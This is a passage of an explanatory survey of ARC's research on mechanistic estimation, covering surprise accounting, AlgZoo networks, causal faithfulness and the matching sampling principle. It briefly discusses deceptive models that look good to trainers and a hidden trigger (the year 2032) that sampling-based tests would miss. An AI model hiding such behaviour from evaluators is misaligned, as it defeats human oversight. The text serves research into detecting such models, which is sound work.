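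Setting unlisted covariances to 0 can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list gives a covariance of 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z, but omits X and Z. The estimator then gives −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², which can't be negative. X and Z are probably correlated, because both are strongly correlated with Y. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy gives them a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Similar failures occur with higher-order cumulants, for which Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

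Training can also make it inadequate to track only low-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work for arbitrary last-layer weights, even in a network with one hidden layer, because the largest cumulants may then have high order.

### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, because it takes a quantity and returns a best guess, but ARC wants to exclude it. Christiano and colleagues distinguished deductive estimators, which reason from a function's definition to its behaviour, from inductive ones, which observe some behaviour and infer that there must be a cause. ARC now calls deductive estimators "mechanistic" and also prefers this word to "heuristic", though it has never formally defined it.

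An example from the Alignment Research Center shows the intended difference. A function takes n bits and returns a number, and the only available argument suggests that its average is 0. An estimator runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling concludes that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return

100 / 2ⁿ,

because it has found a hundred inputs with the value 1 and has no structural reason to change its guess of 0 for the rest. With 20 bits, its answer is about 0.0001.

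Christiano and colleagues find a thousand tests that all give 1 much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration could overturn the tests. But they object that the tests don't show why the function returns 1. Sampling works just as well on a program scrambled beyond recognition, whereas an efficient proof would require unscrambling it. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, a short explanation of this exists, and a mechanistic estimator given that explanation will also return 1. On this view, the estimator gives the strange answer of 100/2ⁿ because it lacks the explanation.

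Winer extends the ban on assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones to every object, including the model's parts. He lists four inferences that it forbids:

- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- Two neurons in different layers were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The same two neurons were correlated on 100 samples from a mechanistically calculated description of an earlier layer, so they are correlated in general.
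- Some very complicated object, derived mechanistically from the model, had a certain average on 100 samples, so that is its true average.

The last two forbid even a method that is mechanistic at every step except one. Winer has deceptive models in mind. Training selects weights that look good to the people doing it, so looking good is weak evidence about whatever they did not examine. Examining the neurons one at a time wouldn't help, because deception would depend on how they interact. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore build an estimate from simple terms that there is no reason to think are correlated.

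The ban on learning from samples does not cover the world outside the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC is willing to estimate it from samples. ARC accepts this because the outside world was not shaped by a training process that rewards deceiving us.

Winer gives a counterexample to show that "mechanistic" does not mean the same thing as "not random". Suppose we want to know how evenly the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) divide into those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. We score each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and call the average score S. We have time to factor 1,000 numbers. Suppose 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a surplus of 40.

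Sampling divides the surplus by the 1,000 numbers examined and estimates S as 0.04. In the mechanistic method, we examine the same numbers but start by presuming that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others. The numbers we haven't factored therefore still contribute 0 to the estimate, so we divide the surplus by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004.

Choosing the 1,000 numbers at random is therefore allowed, as long as nobody assumes that the unexamined numbers are similar. Removing the randomness from sampling doesn't make it mechanistic. Christiano and colleagues imagine an estimator that picks its test inputs with a fixed, complicated formula. It gives the same result every time but still extrapolates from the tested inputs to the rest.

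In this example, the mechanistic answer is probably also more accurate. If the scores behave like coin flips, S will typically be around 1/32,768, whereas a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 3%. But the estimate depends on its two presumptions. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run, but not that they are independent in the required sense, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the primes. If the scores are not independent in this sense, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC holds that there would then be an argument that explains the failure and could be added to π.

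### Testing claims that rest on an undefined word

Winer admits that his readers won't come away with a complete sense of the concept, and ARC says only that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide research. The lack of a precise definition matters little for individual algorithms. Cumulant propagation, for example, is a fully specified program, so anyone can compare it with sampling without deciding what "mechanistic" means.

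The claim that some estimator always does as well as sampling is trivial unless sampling itself is excluded. For example, Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide random networks, some procedure matches sampling's error in about the same time. Sampling itself satisfies that statement, but the result is interesting because the proof constructs a procedure that never samples. Their other main theorem, about a procedure that is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, is informative even if sampling is not excluded.

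The vagueness also makes a general claim hard to refute. If every known mechanistic method does worse than sampling on some network, a defender can reply that a better explanation exists but nobody has found it. If a new method does better than sampling, a sceptic can reply that it extrapolates at some step, and the defender and sceptic have no agreed way to settle this.

Christiano and colleagues describe one difference between deductive and inductive estimates that should show up in an estimator's behaviour. Suppose we are estimating the sum of a function over all inputs, and one input has a value 1 higher than expected. A deductive estimate rises by exactly 1, no matter how we chose the input or how many we had already checked. An inductive estimate can rise by far more, and the amount depends on both factors. One could test a proposed algorithm for this difference. Ordinary sampling would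 fail the test even if it chose inputs by a fixed formula instead of at random, but an algorithm that extrapolates from samples of some internal quantity might still pass.

A method's speed doesn't settle whether it is heuristic either. The fast method for the catastrophe detector with three independent conditions still sampled each condition, which the last item on Winer's list forbids.

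## How can one tell a good explanation from a bad one?

A wrong estimate can come from a bad estimator or from a bad explanation. To test the estimator by itself, the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators proposed rules that its answers should obey for any quantity and any set of arguments. One is linearity:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π),

where a and b are fixed numbers and Π is the set of arguments. Another is respect for proofs. If someone has a proof that Y is not negative, there should be a way to turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. The estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square, which came from an incomplete list of covariances, is the kind of mistake this rule should prevent, since it takes one line to prove that squares are never negative.

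ARC says that these two rules have held up over time but aren't enough to determine an estimator. An algorithm can satisfy both by writing them out as a long list of constraints and solving for estimates that meet them all. But its estimates can then change when it receives an argument with no relevant information.

### Unpredictable errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian probability, the theory of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence, which implies that someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

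One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before calculating any roots, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the sum is 78. The first guess was 12 too high, but nobody could have known in advance whether it would be too high or too low.

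The simplest formal version of the rule is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a part of the set of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

Suppose someone has calculated only √101 and estimates the sum at 90.5. If she is asked what her estimate will be after she also calculates √102, she should answer 90.5.

A more elaborate version, error orthogonality, also covers what the estimator believes about other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then for any X and Y

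G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X that uses no arguments outside Π. The estimator should estimate that the two are uncorrelated. For example, let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose the estimator has received the calculation of this digit but still gives 90 as its estimate of the sum. This estimate will tend to be too low when the digit is high, and vice versa. Adding the digit and subtracting 4.5 would improve it.

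Both versions require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. First, it could satisfy the first equation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′) for them, without improving its other estimates. Second, the equations are hard to use in a search for a good estimator, because even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code and so do not directly constrain what it should return for simple inputs.

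### Why the accuracy version failed

To avoid these problems, Christiano and colleagues replaced the outer estimate with a true average over a known distribution D of quantities. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[ (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X ] = 0,

where the average runs over quantities Y drawn from D, and X is something one can calculate about each of them. If X is the constant 1, the equation requires the errors to average out to zero.

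An estimator is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X to its estimates cannot reduce its average squared error. Suppose each quantity has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and an estimator always estimates 3c₂. Its error is 2c₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimator is accurate with respect to the constant 1 and to itself. It isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2 rather than zero.

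Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always gives an accurate estimator. It therefore seemed like a way to combine arguments, with each argument giving a rough estimate and regression choosing the weights. The researchers tried this on two problems.

The first was to estimate the average product of n variables that follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero. The exact answer comes from dividing the variables into pairs, multiplying the covariances of the pairs, and adding up the results for every possible division. For four variables it is

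Cov(1,2)·Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)·Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)·Cov(2,3).

With twenty variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. An argument can supply part of this sum, and some large parts take little computation. If the variables are split into groups of four (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on) and pair only within their group, the partial sum has 243 terms but equals the product of five brackets like the one above.

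Suppose two arguments supply two partial sums, each with s terms, and k of the terms appear in both. If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, the best weighted sum multiplies each partial sum by s/(s + k). This adds the partial sums if they have no terms in common and averages them if they are identical. Computing the best estimate therefore requires k.

Finding k can be extremely hard. Christiano and colleagues showed how to turn any 3SAT logic puzzle into a pair of partial sums. The first contains a choice between true and false for each variable, and the second contains the seven ways of satisfying each condition. The number of shared terms equals the number of solutions to the puzzle, and nobody knows how to count those solutions efficiently. One can approximate the overlap by drawing random terms from one sum and checking whether they belong to the other, but the time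 this takes can grow exponentially with n if the two sums are almost the same.

The second problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every such choice. For large tables this takes far too long. Presuming independence in different places gives three quick estimates for a table with n rows:

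- The row estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row totals.
- The column estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the column totals.
- The whole-table estimate is n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the grand total.

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For tables of three rows with standard normal entries, regression combines the estimates as roughly 0.87 × (row + column) − 0.30 × whole-table. For a table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, because some rows and columns contain only zeros, and the whole-table estimate is 6/729, or about 0.008. The combined estimate is therefore about −0.002, but the permanent is 0, and no table without negative entries can have a negative permanent.

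The error is tiny, but an estimator that respects proofs should be able to correct it once someone points out that the entries are non-negative. The researchers found no natural correction that kept the accuracy properties. For non-negative tables, a natural way to combine the three estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-table estimate. The result is never negative, and it follows from another presumption of independence. But its errors don't average to zero over any natural distribution the researchers know of. Requiring accuracy would therefore exclude a sensible estimator and admit contrived ones.

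Neither result proves that accuracy is unattainable. The hardness result covers only exact weighted sums, and the claim that no cleverer combination would work is a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues gave up accuracy partly because the distribution D is arbitrary, since a question about one trained network does not come with a list of similar questions and their probabilities. This objection would remain even if both problems had solutions. They still believe that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but know of no satisfactory way to formalize this.

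A cherry-picked argument can mislead even an estimator that satisfies every coherence rule. For example, if an argument about a long sum includes the correct values of all the positive terms but none of the negative ones, the estimate may be far too high. Comparing arguments therefore requires a way to score them.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center's method is to measure how surprising a fact remains once one has the explanation, and to add the surprise that the explanation itself contains. It measures both in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin has one bit and ten correct guesses in a row have ten. The score is

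total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts how often the explanation "worked out" without any reason why it should. The lower the total, the better the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a small logic circuit. Its eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed into both a top half and a bottom half. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine those results, and a seventh combines the last two. Each of these gates is either an AND, which outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Any gate input may first pass through a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

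Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each of the 256 outputs now has log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

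The top half has 15 places where a NOT could stand, counting the one before the final gate, and each has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight places next to the circuit's inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT, and in the other seven, either both do or neither does. Corresponding signals in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If corresponding gates were chosen at random, they would be of different types half the time, which preserves the opposition, and of the same type half the time, which destroys it. The correlation thus halves at each of the three layers of gates and reaches −0.125 at the final OR. This lowers the chance that both of the OR's inputs are FALSE, and raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Adding the pattern of NOTs to the explanation brings its length to 16 bits and leaves 91.17, for a total of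 107.17.

The explanation is now fifteen bits longer and leaves 15.08 fewer bits unexplained, which is hardly an improvement. But the bottom half of the circuit has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Swapping ANDs and ORs and reversing all the inputs reverses a circuit's output, so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Describing the seven pairs of gates takes seven more bits and nothing remains unexplained, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

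| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, ANDs and ORs are swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, but the best explanation need not be one. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to score better than treating the outputs as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation of its answers unless another explanation has a lower total score.

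ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. A circuit of this shape built with coin flips would have the full pattern once in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) attempts. The circuit's designer made the top half at random, copied it with everything reversed, and joined the halves with an OR, so there was no further design to discover unless another pattern arose by accident.

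### How it differs from minimum description length

The sum of two parts resembles minimum description length, a statistical principle that favours the hypothesis with the shortest complete description of the data. That description includes the hypothesis itself and whatever it leaves undetermined about the data. ARC draws a similar comparison with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter.

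The difference is in which choices add bits. A circuit of this shape involves 45 two-way choices: 15 gates that can be AND or OR, and 30 places that may or may not have a NOT. The pattern determines 23 of them once the other 22 are known. A complete description has to include those 22, since nobody could rebuild the circuit without them. Surprise accounting adds no bits for them, because the circuit would always output TRUE however they were set. It adds bits only for the 23 choices that had to come out right.

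Compression and surprise accounting differ even more if the data are the 256 outputs instead of the circuit. "TRUE every time" is a very short description, so it compresses the outputs extremely well, but it doesn't explain why this circuit always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the uniformity of the outputs is the fact to be explained, and restating it doesn't reduce the total surprise.

Much of the procedure is still informal. Counting one bit for the final OR assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and different assumptions about what the circuit might have been would give a different count. Multiplying 0.415 by 256 treats the outputs as independent, although they all come from the same 15 gates. ARC has no fixed language for explanations that would settle which observations can be used without counting any bits for them. The amount of selection is known for this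 circuit only because its designer described how he made it. For a trained network, the number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit on the amount of selection, but that limit may be far too high.

### AlgZoo

In practice, ARC increasingly uses a simpler test, which compares an explanation with sampling by average squared error for a given amount of computation. It generally considers matching sampling easier than fully understanding a network by the standard of surprise accounting. Both measures need test cases, such as those in ARC's AlgZoo, released on 26 January 2026 according to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

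AlgZoo's networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and fall into four families, one for each task. The Alignment Research Center has spent longest on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of stored values (hidden neurons) after each. If h is the list of stored values and x the next number, the update is

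new h = ReLU(W·h + w·x),

where W is a table of weights and w a list of weights. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the quantity to explain is the network's accuracy.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It has to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is just the smaller one, and it errs about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC found that the difference between the network's two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four wedges, the larger coefficient is the one that makes the answer correct. In the other two, which contain the line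 x₀ = x₁, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line, and the inputs between the line and the switch, which it gets wrong, make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000.

This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

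- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because training probably had to push those coefficients together. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But going through the wedges one by one would not acceptably explain a deeper network, because the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth.

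The next network reads three numbers and has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters. Checking every region is already too wasteful, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure of this.

### The network with 432 parameters

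ARC has worked out some parts of a network with 16 hidden neurons that reads ten numbers, but has not managed to explain the whole network. The values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the previous sum of the two neurons, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the inputs 1, 3 and 2, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0). Neurons 1, 6 and 7 use this pair to calculate, among other things, the largest number when one particular position is left out.

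Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to analyse this way, and the small errors in the approximate description add up as the neurons get more complicated. Building a network that does the task is evidence of understanding the task, but only weak evidence of understanding the trained network.

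| Hidden neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | About 40 bits, considered complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | Probably complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | Not complete |

Sampling is hard to beat even on the 432-parameter network, where one run takes about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred runs take about 290,000 and estimate the accuracy with a typical error of two percentage points. Always answering "95%" would be nearly perfect for this network, so one accurate estimate proves little. ARC's test is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and average the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. A better test, which needs more computation, uses networks trained from different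 random seeds. ARC would consider passing either test on a network of this size a major breakthrough.

Several readers on LessWrong took up the challenge. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the values feeding four of the neurons, though less on some subsets of inputs. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. He had not examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

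Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". He then found that the whole calculation is linear once one knows which neurons are active at each step, so ordinary matrix methods apply. Each combination of positions for the two largest numbers has its own linear calculation. The dynamics are quite different when the second-largest number comes before the largest than when it comes after.

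Neither account yet estimates the accuracy, because both rely on patterns observed by running the network instead of deducing them from the weights. When Keane set all the inputs to zero except the two largest, the network was right every time, so its errors on ordinary inputs must come from interference by the other eight numbers. A description of how the network handles the two largest numbers, however precise, explains why it usually succeeds but not why it fails in 4.7% of cases.

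### Causal faithfulness

Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability would instead judge these accounts by their causal faithfulness. They claim that certain parts of a network produce a behaviour, then interfere with those parts and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. For example, they may switch off a neuron or replace its value with the one it had on another input.

This works well on the Boolean circuit. Suppose somebody claims that the final OR gate is the whole explanation. If that were right, the two halves would be unrelated, and giving them separate random inputs would make no difference. But if each half outputs TRUE for half of all inputs, the mixed circuit will output TRUE only 75% of the time. The experiment refutes the claim without requiring anyone to count bits or agree on what the circuit might have been.

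Causal tests can also catch an explanation that gives the right number for the wrong reason. Two mistakes in an estimate may cancel out, and the squared error for that network would not reveal them. Interventions also help with repairing a model, because they show which parts to change to alter its behaviour. Researchers can already apply them to large language models, whereas work using ARC's tests has not yet produced a good explanation of a trained network with 432 parameters.

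An explanation can be causally faithful and still explain almost nothing. "The whole network produces the behaviour" passes every intervention test, so researchers have to add a separate preference for small explanations. Keane found that switching off almost any neuron in the 432-parameter network sharply reduces its accuracy. This rules out explanations that omit most of the neurons, but it doesn't help derive the network's 95.3% accuracy. In ARC's tests, offering the whole network as the explanation gets no credit, because an estimator that can only run the network does no better than sampling.

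Interventions also put a network into states that it may never enter by itself. Ten ordinary inputs almost never include eight zeros, so the network's behaviour when they do may be a poor guide to its normal operation. Causal tests normally average over sampled inputs, so an explanation of the model triggered by the year 2032 can omit the trigger and still pass every intervention on today's inputs. An estimate derived from the weights could in principle include the trigger, though sampling could not confirm the estimate.

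The two standards are closer in practice than they look, because adding noise to a network's weights is itself an intervention. An estimator that predicts the accuracy of a thousand noisy copies cannot be relying on a lucky guess. A stricter test could also require it to predict the effect of switching off each neuron. This requirement is not part of ARC's published test, but it would expose many explanations in which errors happen to cancel.

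## What must an explanation achieve to compete with sampling?

ARC's practical test compares an estimate with sampling on noisy copies of one network. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is a conjecture that extends this comparison to all networks. In a talk, Hilton described the MSP as the idea that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the underlying structure can estimate it at least as well.

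The Alignment Research Center writes M for a network's architecture (its structure without the weights), θ for its parameters, and M_θ for the resulting function, which turns n input bits into a number. If that number is a catastrophe detector's score, M_θ includes the detector. The input x consists of uniformly random bits. Real inputs aren't uniformly random, so M_θ can begin with a generator that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals and passes them to the classifier under study.

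The first version of the principle is as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ C·|θ| such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) takes at most C/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]
- G is mechanistic

Here |π| and |θ| are the sizes of the explanation and the parameters, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on θ or ε.

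The tolerance ε corresponds to a number of samples, N = 1/ε². Drawing N samples takes N runs and has an expected squared error of Var/N, so ε sets both the time limit, 1/ε² runs, and the error limit, ε²·Var. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows 10,000 runs.

The order of the clauses means that a single estimator must work for every network with the same architecture. The explanation may depend on the network but not on the budget, so the same explanation must be used for both quick and slow estimates.

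### Why each condition is there

The time limit prevents G from running the network on every possible input, which would make the explanation unnecessary, and the error limit prevents it from always returning 0.

The error limit includes the variance, so the choice of units doesn't matter. Doubling every output multiplies both the squared error and its limit by four. The variance also makes the principle very demanding for networks that hardly vary. If a network outputs 1 on every input, its variance is 0 and the estimate must be exact at every tolerance. Sampling gives the exact answer with a single run. A mechanistic estimator cannot infer the other outputs from that run, so π must contain a reason why the output is always 1, and G must use that reason in roughly the time of one run.

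The length of π is limited because ARC hopes to learn it during training, alongside θ. Each training step works backwards through the whole network to adjust θ, and if π is no larger than θ, adjusting both should take about as long as adjusting θ twice. ARC also thinks, on philosophical grounds, that this length is enough, because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its own size allows.

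This second reason is open to doubt, because the facts that make an object special may be few while the argument connecting them to its behaviour is long. A program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem takes a few lines, but the proof that it will never find one takes more than a hundred pages. A heuristic explanation can be much shorter than a proof, but the same constant C has to be large enough for every network.

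The remaining condition, that G is mechanistic, excludes sampling itself. It is the only condition that nobody can check by measurement, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

### When the advice contains the answer

ARC points out that the first version has a loophole, because π can contain the value of E[M_θ(x)] and G can copy it. If the outputs are 0 or 1, the expected output is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so n bits are enough to write it down exactly. The estimate is then exact, so it meets every tolerance, and it takes almost no time to compute.

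ARC's repair relies on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it. ARC gives the network a second input c, the context, and asks for the average output over x for a given value of c. In a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess-playing AI should let one predict how often the AI beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. In that case c could be the position and x the players' random choices.

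Somebody has to supply π before c is drawn at random. The estimator then receives c as well, and the error limit becomes

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ],

where E_c averages over contexts and E_x and Var_x refer to random x with the context held fixed. The limits on length and time stay the same. This is the version that ARC stands behind.

A table of answers would need about 10^30 entries for 100 bits of context, far more than the advice π can hold. For ten bits it would need only 1,024, which fit easily into π for a network with a million parameters. The repair works because the principle covers all architectures, including those with long contexts, but it does not prevent memorising the answers to a short list of questions about one network.

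ARC can't demand accuracy in every context, because c might be the code of a program that M_θ runs on x. Since π cannot depend on c, the estimator would have to handle the worst possible program without any advice. But requiring accuracy only on average allows large errors in rare contexts. If the estimator returned 0 instead of 1 in one context out of a million, this would add only 0.000001 to the average squared error. With an average variance of 0.25, that is within the limit for any budget of up to 250,000 runs.

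The repaired definition still has a second loophole. Suppose π is a list of N inputs, and G runs the network on each of them together with c and averages the results. A randomly drawn list has an expected squared error over all contexts exactly equal to the permitted amount, so at least one list must do as well or better. For a network with a million parameters and 100-bit inputs, a million bits of advice could hold 10,000 such inputs, enough for a tolerance of 0.01. This is still sampling, but with a sample chosen because it gives accurate estimates, and only the word "mechanistic" rules it out.

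### A circuit with a mean of 0.49

ARC uses a small example to show how an estimator could compete with sampling. A circuit takes 100 random bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation, which tracks only averages, estimates the circuit's expected output at 0.5, but the true value is 0.49.

The squared error of this naive estimate is (0.5 − 0.49)² = 0.0001. The variance of the output is 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499, so sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of 0.2499/N. The two are equal when

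N = 0.2499 / 0.0001 = 2,499.

The naive estimate is competitive with sampling for budgets of up to about 2,500 runs, so π can be empty. With 10,000 runs, sampling's expected squared error is 0.000025, a quarter of the naive estimate's.

ARC says that sampling can detect the discrepancy with about 10,000 runs. Its typical error is then 0.005, half the gap between 0.49 and 0.5. At 2,500 runs the typical error equals the gap. Between 2,500 and 10,000 runs, sampling gives the better estimate on average, even though a single sample of that size often can't show that the mean is below 0.5.

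The gap is far too large to be due to chance. If the circuit's 2^100 outputs were independent coin flips, their mean would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Something about the circuit must explain the gap, and ARC describes two possibilities.

The circuit may use the same input bits in several places, which correlates signals that mean propagation treats as unrelated. The advice can then list these correlations, and the estimator G can use them to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

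Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first ten bits. These have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit happens to output 1 for about 502 of them. This needs no further explanation, because the mean of 1,024 coin flips typically misses 0.5 by about 0.016. The advice is only that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator runs the circuit once for each setting and gets the exact mean. This fits any budget of at least 1,024 runs, and the naive estimate is good enough for any budget below 2,500, so at least one of the two works for every budget.

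ARC argues from such cases that whenever an estimator does worse than sampling even when given the advice, the advice must have left out some of the structure. ARC notes that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that if you know a fixed method does unusually badly on some problem, you can use that knowledge to improve it.

The one real advantage of random choices is that nobody can prepare for them. If G always tested the same 10,000 inputs, somebody could build a circuit that outputs 0 on those inputs and 1 on all others. A random sample would almost certainly expose it. The principle allows for such a circuit because π comes after θ and can describe which inputs the circuit singles out. π should also have enough room for this description, because the circuit itself has to contain the 10,000 inputs or a rule that generates them.

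### Why ARC asks only for a match

The ten-bit circuit also shows why a mechanistic estimator can't always win by much. Suppose there is time to test only some of the 1,024 settings. ARC's estimator tests as many different settings as it can and counts each of the others as half. Averaged over all circuits whose 1,024 outputs come from coin flips, the expected squared errors are:

| Runs | Sampling | Testing settings and counting the rest as half | Ratio |
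|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.00024 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.00022 | 11 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000006 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | – |

The advantage is smallest, a factor of four, when there is time to test half of the settings. A factor of two comes from never testing a setting twice, and another factor of two comes from not assuming that the untested settings resemble the tested ones. No explanation can do better unless it records some of the outputs, because the outputs for the 512 untested settings are coin flips.

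ARC expects most problems to have a range of budgets like this, where the number of runs is a sizeable fraction of the number needed to resolve everything that has no pattern. A principle stating that the advantage is large for every network and every budget would therefore be false.

The principle is still stronger than it looks, because it can also be applied to cleverer forms of sampling. A program that runs M_θ on m random inputs and averages the results can be treated as a new network that takes m times as long to run and whose output has 1/m of the variance. Matching one run of the new network is the same as matching m runs of the old one, so ARC can almost drop ε. The remaining difficulty is that one estimator has to work for every m.

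The new network could also contain a more efficient method, such as importance sampling, which draws the inputs that matter most more often and corrects for this afterwards. The principle would then imply that a mechanistic estimator can match that method too. Wu and colleagues state the conjecture for any estimation procedure, provided that one has access to the network's training history or to whatever other process selected its parameters. They call it bold because it would mean that reasoning about rules and strategies can replace playing games between chess networks.

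### Average cases and worst cases

The MSP covers all values of θ, including the worst, but averages over c. One can therefore make the problem easier by moving parameters from θ into c:

| Problem | Random (c) | Arbitrary (θ) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | All the weights | Nothing | None needed |
| Two layers, only the second trained | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Describes the second layer |
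| Any network | Only the context | All the weights | Describes the whole network |

Mike Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, calls the version with nothing in θ the average-case MSP. It requires an estimator to match sampling on average over random examples of an architecture. Wu and colleagues' results for wide random networks are of this kind. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives others, for example on the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set. The estimator needs no explanation for these problems because they contain no learned structure.

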